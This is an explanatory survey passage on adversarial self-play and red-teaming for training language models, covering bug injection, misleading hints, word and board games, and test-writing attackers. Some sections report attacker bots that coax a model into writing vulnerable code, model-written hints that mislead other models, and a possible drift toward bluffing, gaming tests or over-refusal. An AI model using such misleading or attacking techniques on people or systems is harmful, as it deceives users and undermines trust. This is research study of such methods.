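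Part of AutoDetect's gain may be distillation, meaning that the smaller model would have learned from GPT-4's answers whatever the questions were. But the choice of questions seems to have mattered too, because Llama2-7b-Chat improved more from questions that targeted its own failures than from questions that targeted GPT-3.5's, even though GPT-4 wrote the answers to both.

*CRAFT* (2026) provides a cleaner test by holding the teacher and the amount of data fixed. It groups a model's failures into weak skills and has a teacher model answer prompts aimed at those skills. Each method of choosing the data, including random selection, uses 1,000 examples and the same training settings.

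*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) suggests that targeting can help only modestly. A variant that generated examples from randomly chosen training items scored 62.38, which was 1.79 points lower than, presumably, the complete system. The main faults in the invalid generated examples were incorrect answers and missing evidence, the same weak point as in the older studies.

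### Adversarial Arena

Amazon obtained variety by having teams build attackers independently. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a secure-programming competition among ten university teams. Five built attacker bots, and five built defenders from the same 8-billion-parameter coding model. In each tournament, every attacker had 200 conversations with each defender, with up to five exchanges per conversation. Four tournaments produced 19,683 usable, labeled conversations.

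An attack succeeded if the defender wrote vulnerable code or helped with a malicious request. A code scanner looked for vulnerabilities, and three experts voted on the conversations that passed the scan. All three agreed on only 224 of the 593 conversations that a majority marked as successful attacks.

The scoring discouraged two familiar shortcuts. Attackers had their success rate multiplied by a diversity score, so repeating one trick earned little. A defender's score was

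average defense success × (utility/100)⁴,

where utility measures performance on harmless tasks and cannot exceed the original model's level. A defender that stopped 95 percent of attacks but kept only 90 percent of its usefulness would score about 62, less than one that stopped 80 percent and lost nothing.

Goyal and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, on conversations in which the defender had replied safely. They could not use the successful attacks directly, because those lacked a good reply to imitate. Training on 9,942 conversations raised the share of secure code on one benchmark from 72.6 to 86.0 percent. Training on 13,336 conversations raised refusals of malicious requests on another benchmark from 57.1 to 73.9 percent. The paper's headline gains of 18.47 and 29.42 percent are relative to the starting scores.

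These results show that a model can learn the behavior in the data by training on it. They don't show that competition improved the data, because Goyal and colleagues didn't compare it with the same number of conversations from another source. They also report no test of the fine-tuned model's general ability. They guarded against over-refusal in the competing defenders, but a higher refusal rate in the Mistral model could have come partly from refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

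### How fixed sets age

A fixed set loses value as models improve. BiDAF scored 5.5 on the test questions that workers had written to defeat it. RoBERTa, trained on all of Bartolo and colleagues' data, scored about 74 on the same questions, close to a human reader's 78.5.

Developers can run the attacker again after each round of training, but the gains shrink. When Cheng and colleagues did this with Llama2-13b-Chat, its instruction-following score rose by 9.0 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 1.7 in the third. Other researchers have directly tested what is lost by using a fixed set. Zhang and colleagues compared fixed with evolving hints in Seirênes, and Wei and colleagues trained a model only to repair stored bugs.

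## Adversarial self-play for mathematical and verbal reasoning

A system that generates new tasks has to find out whether each one has a correct answer. Seirênes, the May 2026 system from the earlier coat example, mostly avoids this because it only adds misleading hints to problems with known answers. One model both writes the hints and solves the problems.

### Three rounds of sampling

For each problem, Zhang and colleagues sample from the model in three rounds:

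1. The model answers the plain problem eight times.
2. With a different prompt, the same model writes two misleading hints.
3. The model answers the problem eight more times with each hint attached.

A verifier compares all 24 answers with the known one. Each hint then earns

solve rate without the hint − solve rate with the hint.

Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed without a hint, and two of eight succeed with the first hint. The first hint earns 7/8 − 2/8 = 0.625. If the second hint accidentally helps and all eight attempts succeed, it earns 7/8 − 1 = −0.125.

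The reward also cannot exceed the model's solve rate without the hint. If the model solves one in eight attempts without the hint and none in eight with it, the reward is only 0.125, because the model would probably have failed anyway. A pure attacker's reward, which counts only failures, would be 1. The Seirênes reward is a form of regret, which PAIRED uses to reward its maze designer, and the model without the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist.

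One published example shows why the subtraction is useful. The problem is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that keep their value when their digits are read in the base one above the largest digit. The answer is 279, which is the 271 numbers that contain a 9 plus the numbers from 1 to 8. The hint suggested that only numbers with digits no larger than 2 qualify, which would give 26. In one failed attempt, the model answered 271 because it forgot the numbers from 1 to 8, not because it adopted the hint's rule, and it might make the same mistake without a hint.

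But eight attempts give only a rough estimate. If a model solves a problem half the time and the hint has no effect, the difference between the two solve rates still has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the hint-writer can learn only from the average over many problems.

### Three training streams

Seirênes trains the shared weights on three streams of data: plain answers, hinted answers, and the hints themselves. It uses ordinary GRPO for both kinds of answers, comparing each hinted answer only with others that had the same hint. For the hints, it raises each one's probability in proportion to its reward, or lowers it if the reward is negative. Each stream has its own queue, and the model updates whenever a queue reaches 128 groups of answers or 256 hints. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong never enter the queues.

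In the example, the standard deviation σ that scales GRPO's update is 0.33 for the plain answers and 0.43 for the hinted ones, so the hint makes the problem slightly more instructive. A hint would help more with a problem that the model always solves, because σ is then 0 and the model learns nothing from ordinary GRPO. If the hint caused two failures in eight answers, σ would rise to 0.43.

Seirênes retires a problem once the model solves it in every attempt, both with and without hints. In a run with the 4-billion-parameter model, it had retired 52 percent of 6,853 problems by step 206. When Zhang and colleagues retested the retired problems without hints, the model solved them in 98.9 percent of attempts. The figure was 95.5 percent for a comparison run that retired problems based only on attempts without hints.

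The reward is highest when every attempt fails, not at intermediate difficulty. In the example, a hint that made all eight attempts fail would earn the maximum of 0.875, although those answers would give GRPO no training signal. In practice, hints usually had a much smaller effect than the example's drop from seven correct answers to two. The average solve rate fell by more than five percentage points in only 19.4 percent of training steps.

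### Gains over the starting model and over ordinary training

Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 7.2 to 10.2 points over the starting models on seven mathematics benchmarks, measured without hints. A stricter baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning on the same budget, using either Dr. GRPO or DAPO, a popular refinement of GRPO.

| Base model | Before training | Best ordinary training | Seirênes | Gain over start | Gain over ordinary training |
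|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.8 | 53.7 | 58.0 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

Ordinary training therefore accounts for roughly half of each headline gain, and the hints for at most 3.8 to 5.5 points. The scores have no error margins. Dr. GRPO is included only in the comparison for the 4-billion-parameter model, where it beat DAPO by 1.6 points, so a stronger baseline might narrow the other two gaps.

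Memorized test problems are unlikely to explain the gains. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest held after all three models were released, the smaller Qwen3 model scored 70.8 with Seirênes and 64.9 with Dr. GRPO.

Seirênes generates 24 answers per problem, compared with eight in a standard run, so its gains might simply come from more computation. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran three methods for 40 hours each on identical hardware: DAPO with eight answers per problem, DAPO with 24, and Seirênes with eight plain and 16 hinted answers. Seirênes improved faster on AIME 2025 and finished highest, with its score still rising. This is good evidence that hinted answers help more than additional plain ones, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

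A separate test varied the number of hints per problem. One hint gave most of the benefit, two did better, and four did best but required more resources than the researchers had for full runs.

### Evolving and fixed hints

Fixed hints, like the fixed training sets in the previous section, lose value as a model improves. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on hints it had written before training began, and separately on hints from Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger Google model. Both runs did better than training without hints, but they leveled off below the run with evolving hints.

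The hints' effect during training suggests why. The share of steps in which the model's own fixed hints lowered the average solve rate by more than five points fell from 8.7 percent in the first half of the run to 3.9 percent in the second. For Gemini's hints, it fell from 3.9 to 1.0 percent, while for the evolving hints it rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.4 percent. Gemini is the stronger model, but its hints were less effective attacks than the smaller model's own, perhaps because they contained mistakes the smaller model was not prone to make.

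Unlike the fixed hints, the evolving hints are new each time and come from a writer that is itself in training. Zhang and colleagues did not test an untrained writer that produces new hints throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of new hints from the effect of training the writer.

One hint per problem from the trained 4-billion-parameter hint-writer also lowered other models' average scores, from 39.6 to 35.7 for GPT-5.1 and from 78.4 to 73.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. The hints typically began with a valid step and then added an unjustified one, for example by extending a true fact about equal areas into a false claim of symmetry. The test had no control with a harmless remark of similar length, so part of the drop may come from having any extra text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the same skill could be used to mislead other systems.

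Training made the model more resistant to distraction on some types of question than on others. Irrelevant material added to test questions lowered the starting model's accuracy by 10.5 points on average and the trained model's by 8.1. Most of this improvement came from questions on general academic subjects, where the loss fell from 9.4 to 4.9 points. On elementary word problems, the loss stayed at about 3 points. Models that other researchers had trained with helpful hints lost slightly more accuracy than the starting model, possibly because they had learned to trust text added to a question.

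### Corrupting the solution

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, February 2026) introduces GASP, a method that puts misleading text in the model's own work. GASP takes a correct solution the model has written and cuts it off at the beginning or after a quarter, half or three quarters of its length. The model, acting as attacker, then rewrites roughly the next tenth of the solution so that it contains a false statement, for instance by changing "10 − 1 = 9" to "10 − 1 = 8". In its other role, the model has to continue from the corrupted text and still reach the right answer.

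In GASP, the attacker earns 1 when the final answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. This pure attacker's reward is safer here than in task generation, because GASP trains only on problems that the starting model solved in all four attempts. The solve rate without corruption is therefore close to 1, which makes the reward nearly the same as the difference that Seirênes calculates.

At first the model almost never recovers, so GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce. GASP uses groups of 64 attempts. If 1 percent of attempts recover, 47 percent of groups contain at least one success, but if 0.1 percent recover, only 6 percent do.

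Li and colleagues therefore add examples of recovery. They show the model the original and corrupted passages side by side and ask for a short correction. Training then makes that correction more likely when the model sees only the corrupted version. In symbols, the objective is

GRPO objective + λ × log π(correction | corrupted solution),

where π is the model's probability and λ is a small weight (0.07 for most of the models) that shrinks to zero towards the end of training.

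Li and colleagues argue that the model learns more from its own corrections than from ones written by GPT-5. To a first approximation, the improvement from one training step is proportional to the probability that the model already gives the correction. A perfect correction in an unfamiliar style changes little at first, because the model would hardly ever write it. The argument assumes that the corrections are otherwise comparable, including in how strongly each one affects the weights.

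The table shows how often two of the four tested models reached the right answer on GSM8k problems after GPT-5 had corrupted part of a solution.

| Attacker in training | Corrections by | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| The model, trained | None | 28.5% | 34.4% |
| The model, not trained as attacker | The model | 33.2% | 40.2% |
| The model, trained | GPT-5 | 38.5% | 46.4% |
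| GPT-5 | The model | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| The model, trained (GASP) | The model | 81.2% | 85.7% |

The model's own corrections account for most of the improvement over plain adversarial self-play. Recovery also falls by more than half if the attacker is not trained. Yet the model trained against GPT-5, which did not adapt to the learner, came within about three points of the one trained against the trained attacker. A strong attacker may therefore not need to adapt if it keeps producing new attacks, unlike the fixed Gemini hints in Seirênes. GPT-5 also wrote the corruptions in the test, so the model that trained against it had an advantage.

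Accuracy on uncorrupted GSM8k problems rose by 4.5 to 11.6 points across all four models, compared with 1.3 to 2.4 points for self-play without corrections. These comparisons lack a control model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning on clean problems. In Seirênes, such training accounted for about half of the headline gain, so the attacks may have contributed little to the improvement in clean accuracy.

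Some of the other gains look too large to come entirely from better reasoning. Li and colleagues slightly reworded CommonsenseQA questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly on all four attempts. The untrained model's accuracy fell to 19.8 percent, about chance for five options, and GASP raised it to 94.7 percent. Small changes in wording should not reduce a competent model to guessing, so something else, such as the expected answer format, may have lowered the starting score.

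Learning to recover from planted errors helped Qwen3-4B much less with its own errors. After GASP training, it recovered from 98.2 percent of the errors that GPT-5 planted in solutions to GSM8k problems the smaller model could solve reliably. When Li and colleagues showed the model its own incorrect solutions, it corrected only 9.3 percent, up from 2.3 percent before training. A planted error interrupts a solution the model knows how to complete, whereas its own errors often occur on problems it can't solve.

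### A word game

Competitive games need no answer key because their rules determine who wins. In *Adversarial Taboo*, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it unknowingly. The attacker may not say the word. The defender can win by announcing a correct guess but loses if the guess is wrong. A simple text search can determine the winner.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, used this game in a method called SPAG. They first trained two open models to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself, because the models could not reliably follow the rules. Each model then played against a copy of itself, using secret words drawn from the 50,000 most common English words. After each of three rounds of play, they trained each model on the winners' moves, mixed with ordinary instruction-following data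 to preserve its general skills.

Imitating GPT-4 and training on ordinary instructions raised LLaMA-2-7B's average on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge from 49.2 to 51.2, and Baichuan-2-13B's from 54.2 to 55.8. Self-play then raised the averages to 52.6 and 56.8, gains of 1.4 and 1.0 points.

Self-play on either of two cooperative guessing games left LLaMA-2-7B slightly below its starting score. Cheng and colleagues credit the adversarial rules for SPAG's better results, but one of the cooperative games was about guessing cities, a much narrower subject than the whole English vocabulary. They also warn that SPAG may teach models to bluff or cheat, a risk they did not study.

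### Self-play on board and card games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the imitation stage and trained a model simultaneously on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, a simplified poker game with three cards. The model plays both sides and earns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Two equally good players each win about half the time, which maximizes the variance of the outcome. Self-play therefore stays at a useful difficulty without the specially designed rewards of Absolute Zero or R-Zero. SPIRAL's models won between 50 and 53 percent of games against versions of themselves from 16 steps earlier. This shows that the matches stayed even, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its earlier self.

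An even match between players can still be unfair to one side, because the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage. SPIRAL corrects for this with a separate running average b of past results for each side of each game, and trains on

advantage = result − b.

Suppose the first player wins 70 percent of games and loses the rest, so its average reward b is 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. Subtracting b from the reward of 1 for a win gives an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, who had the harder task. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after 100 to 200 training steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent.

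The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. In the comparison runs, the model imitated 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | Imitating a larger model's games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
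| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains of 8 to 10.5 points were all in base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. The two models that had such training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Games may be teaching base models general habits, such as working through a question before answering, that models normally acquire in other ways. Kuhn Poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nine-tenths of the full gain, which also suggests that the improvement comes more from general habits than from game-specific skills.

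Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5 percent at step 384, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. The reasoning scores are better evidence for this than the win rate, which would also rise if the model had really improved.

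### Generating the games

Self-play soon exhausts SPIRAL's three games, and people then have to write new ones. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses language models to write them instead, starting from three templates based on SPIRAL's games. One model describes a new game, and another writes the code for its rules. The template's code, which the models can't change, assigns the rewards and controls what each player sees.

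A game that runs without errors must also pass two comparisons. First, a model from a different family writes a second version from the same description, and the system plays identical moves in both. If the results ever differ, the system rejects the game. It also rejects any game that duplicates an earlier one. The models produced 76 working games, of which 75 passed the basic tests but only 26 entered the collection, so these two comparisons seem to have removed most of the rejected games. A subtler fault appeared in a negotiation game where every possible trade left at least one side worse off, so competent players never traded and every game was a draw. Li and colleagues added a test with competent players to catch such faults.

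The collection has 336 game versions, counting SPIRAL's three games and variations in rules, board size and notation. A model trained on the collection first imitates games that Qwen3-32B played against itself, and then plays against itself.

SPIRAL's running averages work poorly in the second stage because each version comes up too rarely. GameSmith instead plays each sampled game five times. For each result, it computes a baseline by averaging the mean of the other four results with a prediction based on the rules, the size of the game and the side played. If the other four results average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, and a win, which scores 1, has an advantage of 0.7. GameSmith then adjusts the advantage for how strong the position was at each move.

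The next table shows average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks. The three middle columns compare imitation of the same teacher on equal amounts of text, and the last column adds self-play to GameSmith's imitation stage.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reasoning problems | SPIRAL's games | GameSmith's games | GameSmith with self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
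| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from imitating a larger model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation added 17.0 points and self-play added 2.4. Across the four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, and these gains depended on the new baseline. With SPIRAL's method on the same games, self-play added only 0.2 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and made two of the models slightly worse.

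Adding more families of games helped more than adding more recorded games. With the number of recorded games held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 after training on four families and 63.5 after training on 23. With all 29 families, about 1,000 recorded games were enough to reach 62.3, and adding more made little difference.

### Which abilities transferred

Imitating GameSmith's games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 28.5 points on logical deduction and by 18.9 on keeping track of positions and objects, the two abilities that the games exercise most. Its mathematics score rose by 13.2 points and its knowledge score by 6.7. The self-play stage also helped most with logical deduction, adding another 6.5 points.

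The transfer to mathematics is the more surprising one, because none of the games includes mathematics problems. Li and colleagues note that many of the generated betting and negotiation games require arithmetic to score a hand or a set of goods. Consistent with this, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 6.1 points higher in mathematics when trained on the generated games than when trained on SPIRAL's three games, which need less calculation. Its scores in logical deduction and tracking were slightly lower.

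To look for transfer in the reasoning itself, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions from SPIRAL's models. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions, as expected for a technique that suits fewer problems. The same habits appear in both settings, but the labels don't show that the games produced them.

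Transfer to factual knowledge was the least reliable. Baichuan-2-13B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 59.0 to 57.8 after SPAG. Mistral-Nemo gained nothing on knowledge from GameSmith's imitation stage and did far better with ordinary reasoning problems. SPIRAL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, by 11.3 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 1.3. Tic-tac-toe and poker contain no academic facts, so Qwen3-4B-Base probably became better at using what it already knew.

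## Adversarial self-play for software engineering

Codebases usually come with tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right results, so a repair can be verified automatically. Wei and colleagues at Meta used this in self-play SWE-RL, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. One model plants a bug in real code and weakens the tests that would reveal it. The same model is then shown what was removed from the tests and tries to repair the code.

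For each codebase, the model gets a sandbox containing the source code and all its dependencies, along with a command line and a text editor. It gets no information about which tests exist, how to run them or what language the project uses.

### The bug's five files

Take an invented calendar library in which years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. In its role as injector, the model explores the library and submits five files:

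1. A script that runs a chosen set of tests.
2. A list of the files that contain those tests.
3. A parser, which turns the tests' output into a list of passes and failures.
4. A patch (a list of changes) that creates the bug. Here it deletes the rule about century years, so the library treats 1900 as a leap year.
5. A second patch that weakens the tests. Here it deletes the line that checks 1900.

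The second patch imitates real bugs, which survive because no test covers them. Reversing the patch gives the missing test, which supplies the repair task.

Wei and colleagues compared three ways of instructing the injector. When they simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned the least from these. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, because the solver had to work out what was missing. It worked best to alternate that instruction with one to search the project's history and undo past fixes and improvements.

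### Checking the bug

Before any repair begins, the system runs the submitted files. The listed test files must exist and include every file that the weakening patch changes. The parser must work, and enough tests must pass on the original code. The bug must change a minimum number of code files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail. Some of those failures must disappear once the system applies the weakening patch.

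The last check, inverse mutation testing, detects changes unrelated to the bug. The system restores one changed file at a time, leaves the others broken and runs the original tests. Restoring each file must make at least one failing test pass. If the injector had also altered the library's printing code without causing any test to fail, restoring that file would not fix any failing tests, and the system would reject the bug.

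This check also excludes some good bugs. If two broken files affect exactly the same tests, restoring only one of them may not make any failing test pass, so the system can reject a bug because its parts are closely connected.

### Repairs, and failed repairs as new bugs

To set up the repair, the system applies both patches and deletes the project's version history so that the model can't look up the original code. The prompt contains the reversed weakening patch and a standard request to make the code pass. In the example, the prompt includes the missing check for 1900, and the model has to restore the century rule.

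The system restores the original test files before scoring the repair, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. The solver's reward is 1 if all the selected tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward, under the formula given earlier, is highest for valid bugs that the solver fixes only occasionally.

Suppose the model's repair treats every century year as a common year. The library now handles 1900 correctly but not 2000, so the repair fails the tests. The system turns this faulty code into a new task, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. The solver has to fix the code so that it passes the same tests.

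Removing code creates tasks in which something is missing, but many real bugs are complete code that does the wrong thing. Higher-order bugs add this second kind, and they come from the model's own mistakes in attempted repairs. Wei and colleagues do not turn failed repairs of higher-order bugs into further bugs, because these would be more likely to overlap with existing ones.

### Gains over training on human-written issues

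Wei and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model, saved before its reinforcement learning stage, and trained it for 150 steps on 512 GPUs. Its score rose by 10.4 points (about 52 more issues solved) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked, and by 7.8 points (about 57 more) on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731.

Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, while the self-play tasks consisted of tests, so the model applied what it had learned to a different form of task. Wei and colleagues also tried having the model write issue descriptions during self-play, but the descriptions copied the tests, made little sense or all followed the same pattern.

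A comparison run used the same starting model, settings and codebases, but trained on human-written issues and their tests. Self-play scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. Wei and colleagues conclude that self-generated tasks provide a richer learning signal than human-made ones. The number of tasks could also explain the result, since each codebase has a limited number of recorded issues but the injector can keep producing new tasks from it.

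The benchmarks have known faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some tests are flawed and that the benchmark has leaked into models' training data. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Meta's two runs started from the same model and were tested on the same issues, so these faults cast more doubt on the size of the gains than on which run did better.

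Meta's experiment used a 32-billion-parameter model, which is far below the level of current frontier models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested frontier models on 100 tasks selected to be difficult for them, with a median solution that changes 471 lines of code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3 percent. Meta's experiment does not show whether a model at that level would still learn anything from planted bugs. Training also became unstable and the model began producing gibberish, which prevented longer runs.

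### Whether adversarial pressure drives the gains

Wei and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and tested the resulting models on all 1,231 issues. Training the model only to inject bugs lowered its score, so learning to break code does not by itself teach a model to repair it.

Training only on repair, using valid and solvable bugs stored from early self-play runs, did worse than full self-play. The repair-only run lacked both new bugs and practice at injecting bugs, so the result does not show which of the two mattered.

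In another run, the injector earned 1 for any valid bug, whether or not the solver could fix it, and −1 for an invalid one. Ignoring difficulty in this way made almost no difference to the final score.

That result weakens the claim that adversarial pressure drives the gains. An injector rewarded only for validity has no incentive to make the solver fail, yet the system worked almost as well. The solver still received a steady supply of new, valid bugs, written by a model that was changing as it learned to repair code. Failed repairs presumably still became higher-order bugs, which would have provided difficult tasks even without an injector rewarded for difficulty.

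Wei and colleagues suggest that the difficulty reward was too noisy to be useful. The injector receives one number, based on eight attempts, and must infer which of the bug's many features affected it. Even for a bug of ideal difficulty, all eight attempts will sometimes fail by chance, and the injector then receives almost the same penalty as for an invalid bug. A more precise measure of difficulty might therefore have helped more.

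A more direct test would compare a trained injector with a frozen one that also keeps producing new bugs. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, ran nearly this comparison on single Python functions with a 7-billion-parameter model. Their trained injector earned the full reward only for bugs of intermediate difficulty. The repair model fixed 29.1 percent of the 508 test bugs after self-play and 27.9 percent after training with the frozen injector, a difference of about six bugs. The run with the frozen injector also trained on some realistic example bugs, which may have narrowed the gap, although adding such examples to self-play raised the repair model's score by only 0.4 points.

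Seirênes did benefit from evolving hints, but its comparison with fixed hints likewise did not separate new material from a trained opponent.

Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason not to make the injector as good at winning as possible. A sufficiently clever injector could write tests that fail at random, or scramble an entire codebase so that the solver could never find the fault. It could also combine several moderately difficult bugs into one task and add more as the solver improved, without ever introducing a new kind of problem. The researchers recommend using large and varied collections of real code and keeping the injector close to its initial instructions.

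### Realistic bugs and useful difficulty

Choi and colleagues found that self-play drifted towards difficult but unrealistic bugs. Tests can show that code is broken, but not that a programmer would have broken it that way. The repair model improved early in training, then got worse at fixing bugs that people had written or edited.

To prevent this drift, they collected 900 reference bugs from people and language models. They mixed these into the repair model's training and gave the bug-writer a bonus when its changes resembled the reference bugs more closely than its recent changes had on average. The bonus alone raised the repair rate from 29.1 to 30.9 percent, and both measures together raised it to 36.1 percent. This combined gain of 7.0 points compares with 1.2 points from training the bug-writer in ordinary self-play. Part of the combined gain may come from practice on bugs similar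 to the test bugs, because the reference and test bugs came from the same four sources.

Other researchers have found smaller gains with their own versions of self-play SWE-RL. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 36,000 generated tasks over three rounds. Its score rose from 42.6 to 47.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 17.2 to 20.7 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. After two more rounds, its SWE-bench Verified score had nearly leveled off at 48.0 percent.

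Xiao and colleagues' own method reached 50.4 percent after three rounds. A second model summarizes the solver's past attempts as a list of recurring failures and useful techniques, and the generator writes tasks based on that list. Without the list, the score was 46.2 percent, slightly below self-play SWE-RL. A description of what went wrong seems to have helped the generator more than a solve rate does.

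Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, report an even smaller gain. Their version of self-play SWE-RL raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7 to 29.1 percent. This 1.4-point gain is about the same size as the standard deviation across repeated evaluations of the same model (1.3 points). Meta's gains may be larger partly because it started with a model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

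The difficulty of the bugs may also have limited the gain. Liang and colleagues examined 63 generated bugs, with four repair attempts at each. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and succeeded on three, so 79 percent of the bugs provided no learning signal for GRPO. Some of these uniform results are due to chance, since each bug had only four attempts.

Many of the bugs were still fixable, since a stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once. Liang and colleagues' own method, which has the weaker model imitate the stronger one's repairs before returning to reinforcement learning, reached 31.7 percent. Bug difficulty therefore affects the solver's training, even though rewarding the injector for difficulty achieved little in Meta's experiment.

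### Writing tests that break programs

An attacker can also write tests that the code fails, instead of changing the code. The main danger is that a test may be wrong. For example, if a test requires 1900 to be a leap year, a correct program fails it, and training pushes the model that writes the code towards the error.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write short programs and another to write tests that break them. Each programming question comes with a reference solution. The test-writer reads the question and a candidate program, then writes five tests, each with an input and an expected output.

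The system runs every input through the reference solution and discards duplicates and inputs that cause an error. If a test's expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test, so a correct program does not lose reward when the test-writer miscalculates. This matters because even the trained 7-billion-parameter test-writer got only about 37 percent of its tests right on a separate benchmark.

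A test can be unfair even if the reference solution passes it. If a question does not specify the order of a list, a correct program can fail because its order differs from the reference's. The method also needs a correct solution to every question in advance. In self-play SWE-RL, the original codebase serves as the reference solution, because the selected tests must pass on it before the injector adds a bug.

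Half of the test-writer's reward is the share of its tests that are valid, counting only those whose expected output was right before correction. The other half measures difficulty as

½ × (pass rate on old tests − pass rate on new tests + 1).

The old tests are those that earlier programs for the same question failed. If a program passes 60 percent of these and 40 percent of the new ones, the difficulty score is 0.6. If four of the five new tests were valid, the total reward is the average of 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.7. The code-writer has to pass both old and new tests, which discourages it from reintroducing bugs it has already fixed.

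Wang and colleagues use separate models for programs and tests because a single model could write easy tests for its own programs. In their self-play comparison, they prevent this by hiding the program from the model when it writes tests. The table shows average scores on three programming benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | Dataset's own tests | Self-play, program hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
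| 1.5 billion | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| 3 billion | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 7 billion | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning with tests of any kind. Code-A1 added 0.3 to 1.0 points over the tests that came with the training questions. Wang and colleagues describe those tests as written by people, although the dataset is labeled synthetic in its title.

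The smallest model's score fell from 57.0 to 55.0 when the test-writer could not see the program. One program, which had to find sets of three numbers that add up to zero, passed the dataset's tests but mishandled repeated answers. Later in training, the test-writer found this fault with inputs such as −2 followed by four 1s.

Wang and colleagues also used the trained test-writer to produce a fixed set of tests, then trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter code-writer on them. This code-writer scored 56.8, compared with 55.4 for one trained on fixed tests from an untrained test-writer, so training the test-writer produced better tests. Letting the test-writer adapt during the code-writer's training added only another 0.2 points.

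*ATGen* (2025) reverses the roles and trains a test-writer against increasingly difficult faulty programs. It looks for programs that pass the test-writer's current test but fail the full set of tests. Asking a model to write such programs would be easier but might teach the test-writer to detect artificial faults instead of realistic ones.

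## Why robustness training can lower or raise general ability

Most of the models in the last two sections got better at mathematics or programming by training against an attacker. A few years earlier, researchers working on image classifiers had come to expect such training to lower accuracy on ordinary images. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cites drops of up to 10 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and 15 percent on the much larger ImageNet.

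The theory of this loss dates mostly from 2018 to 2020. It concerns image classifiers and language models that are tiny by current standards, so it can explain why a loss might occur but not how large it would be in a current model.

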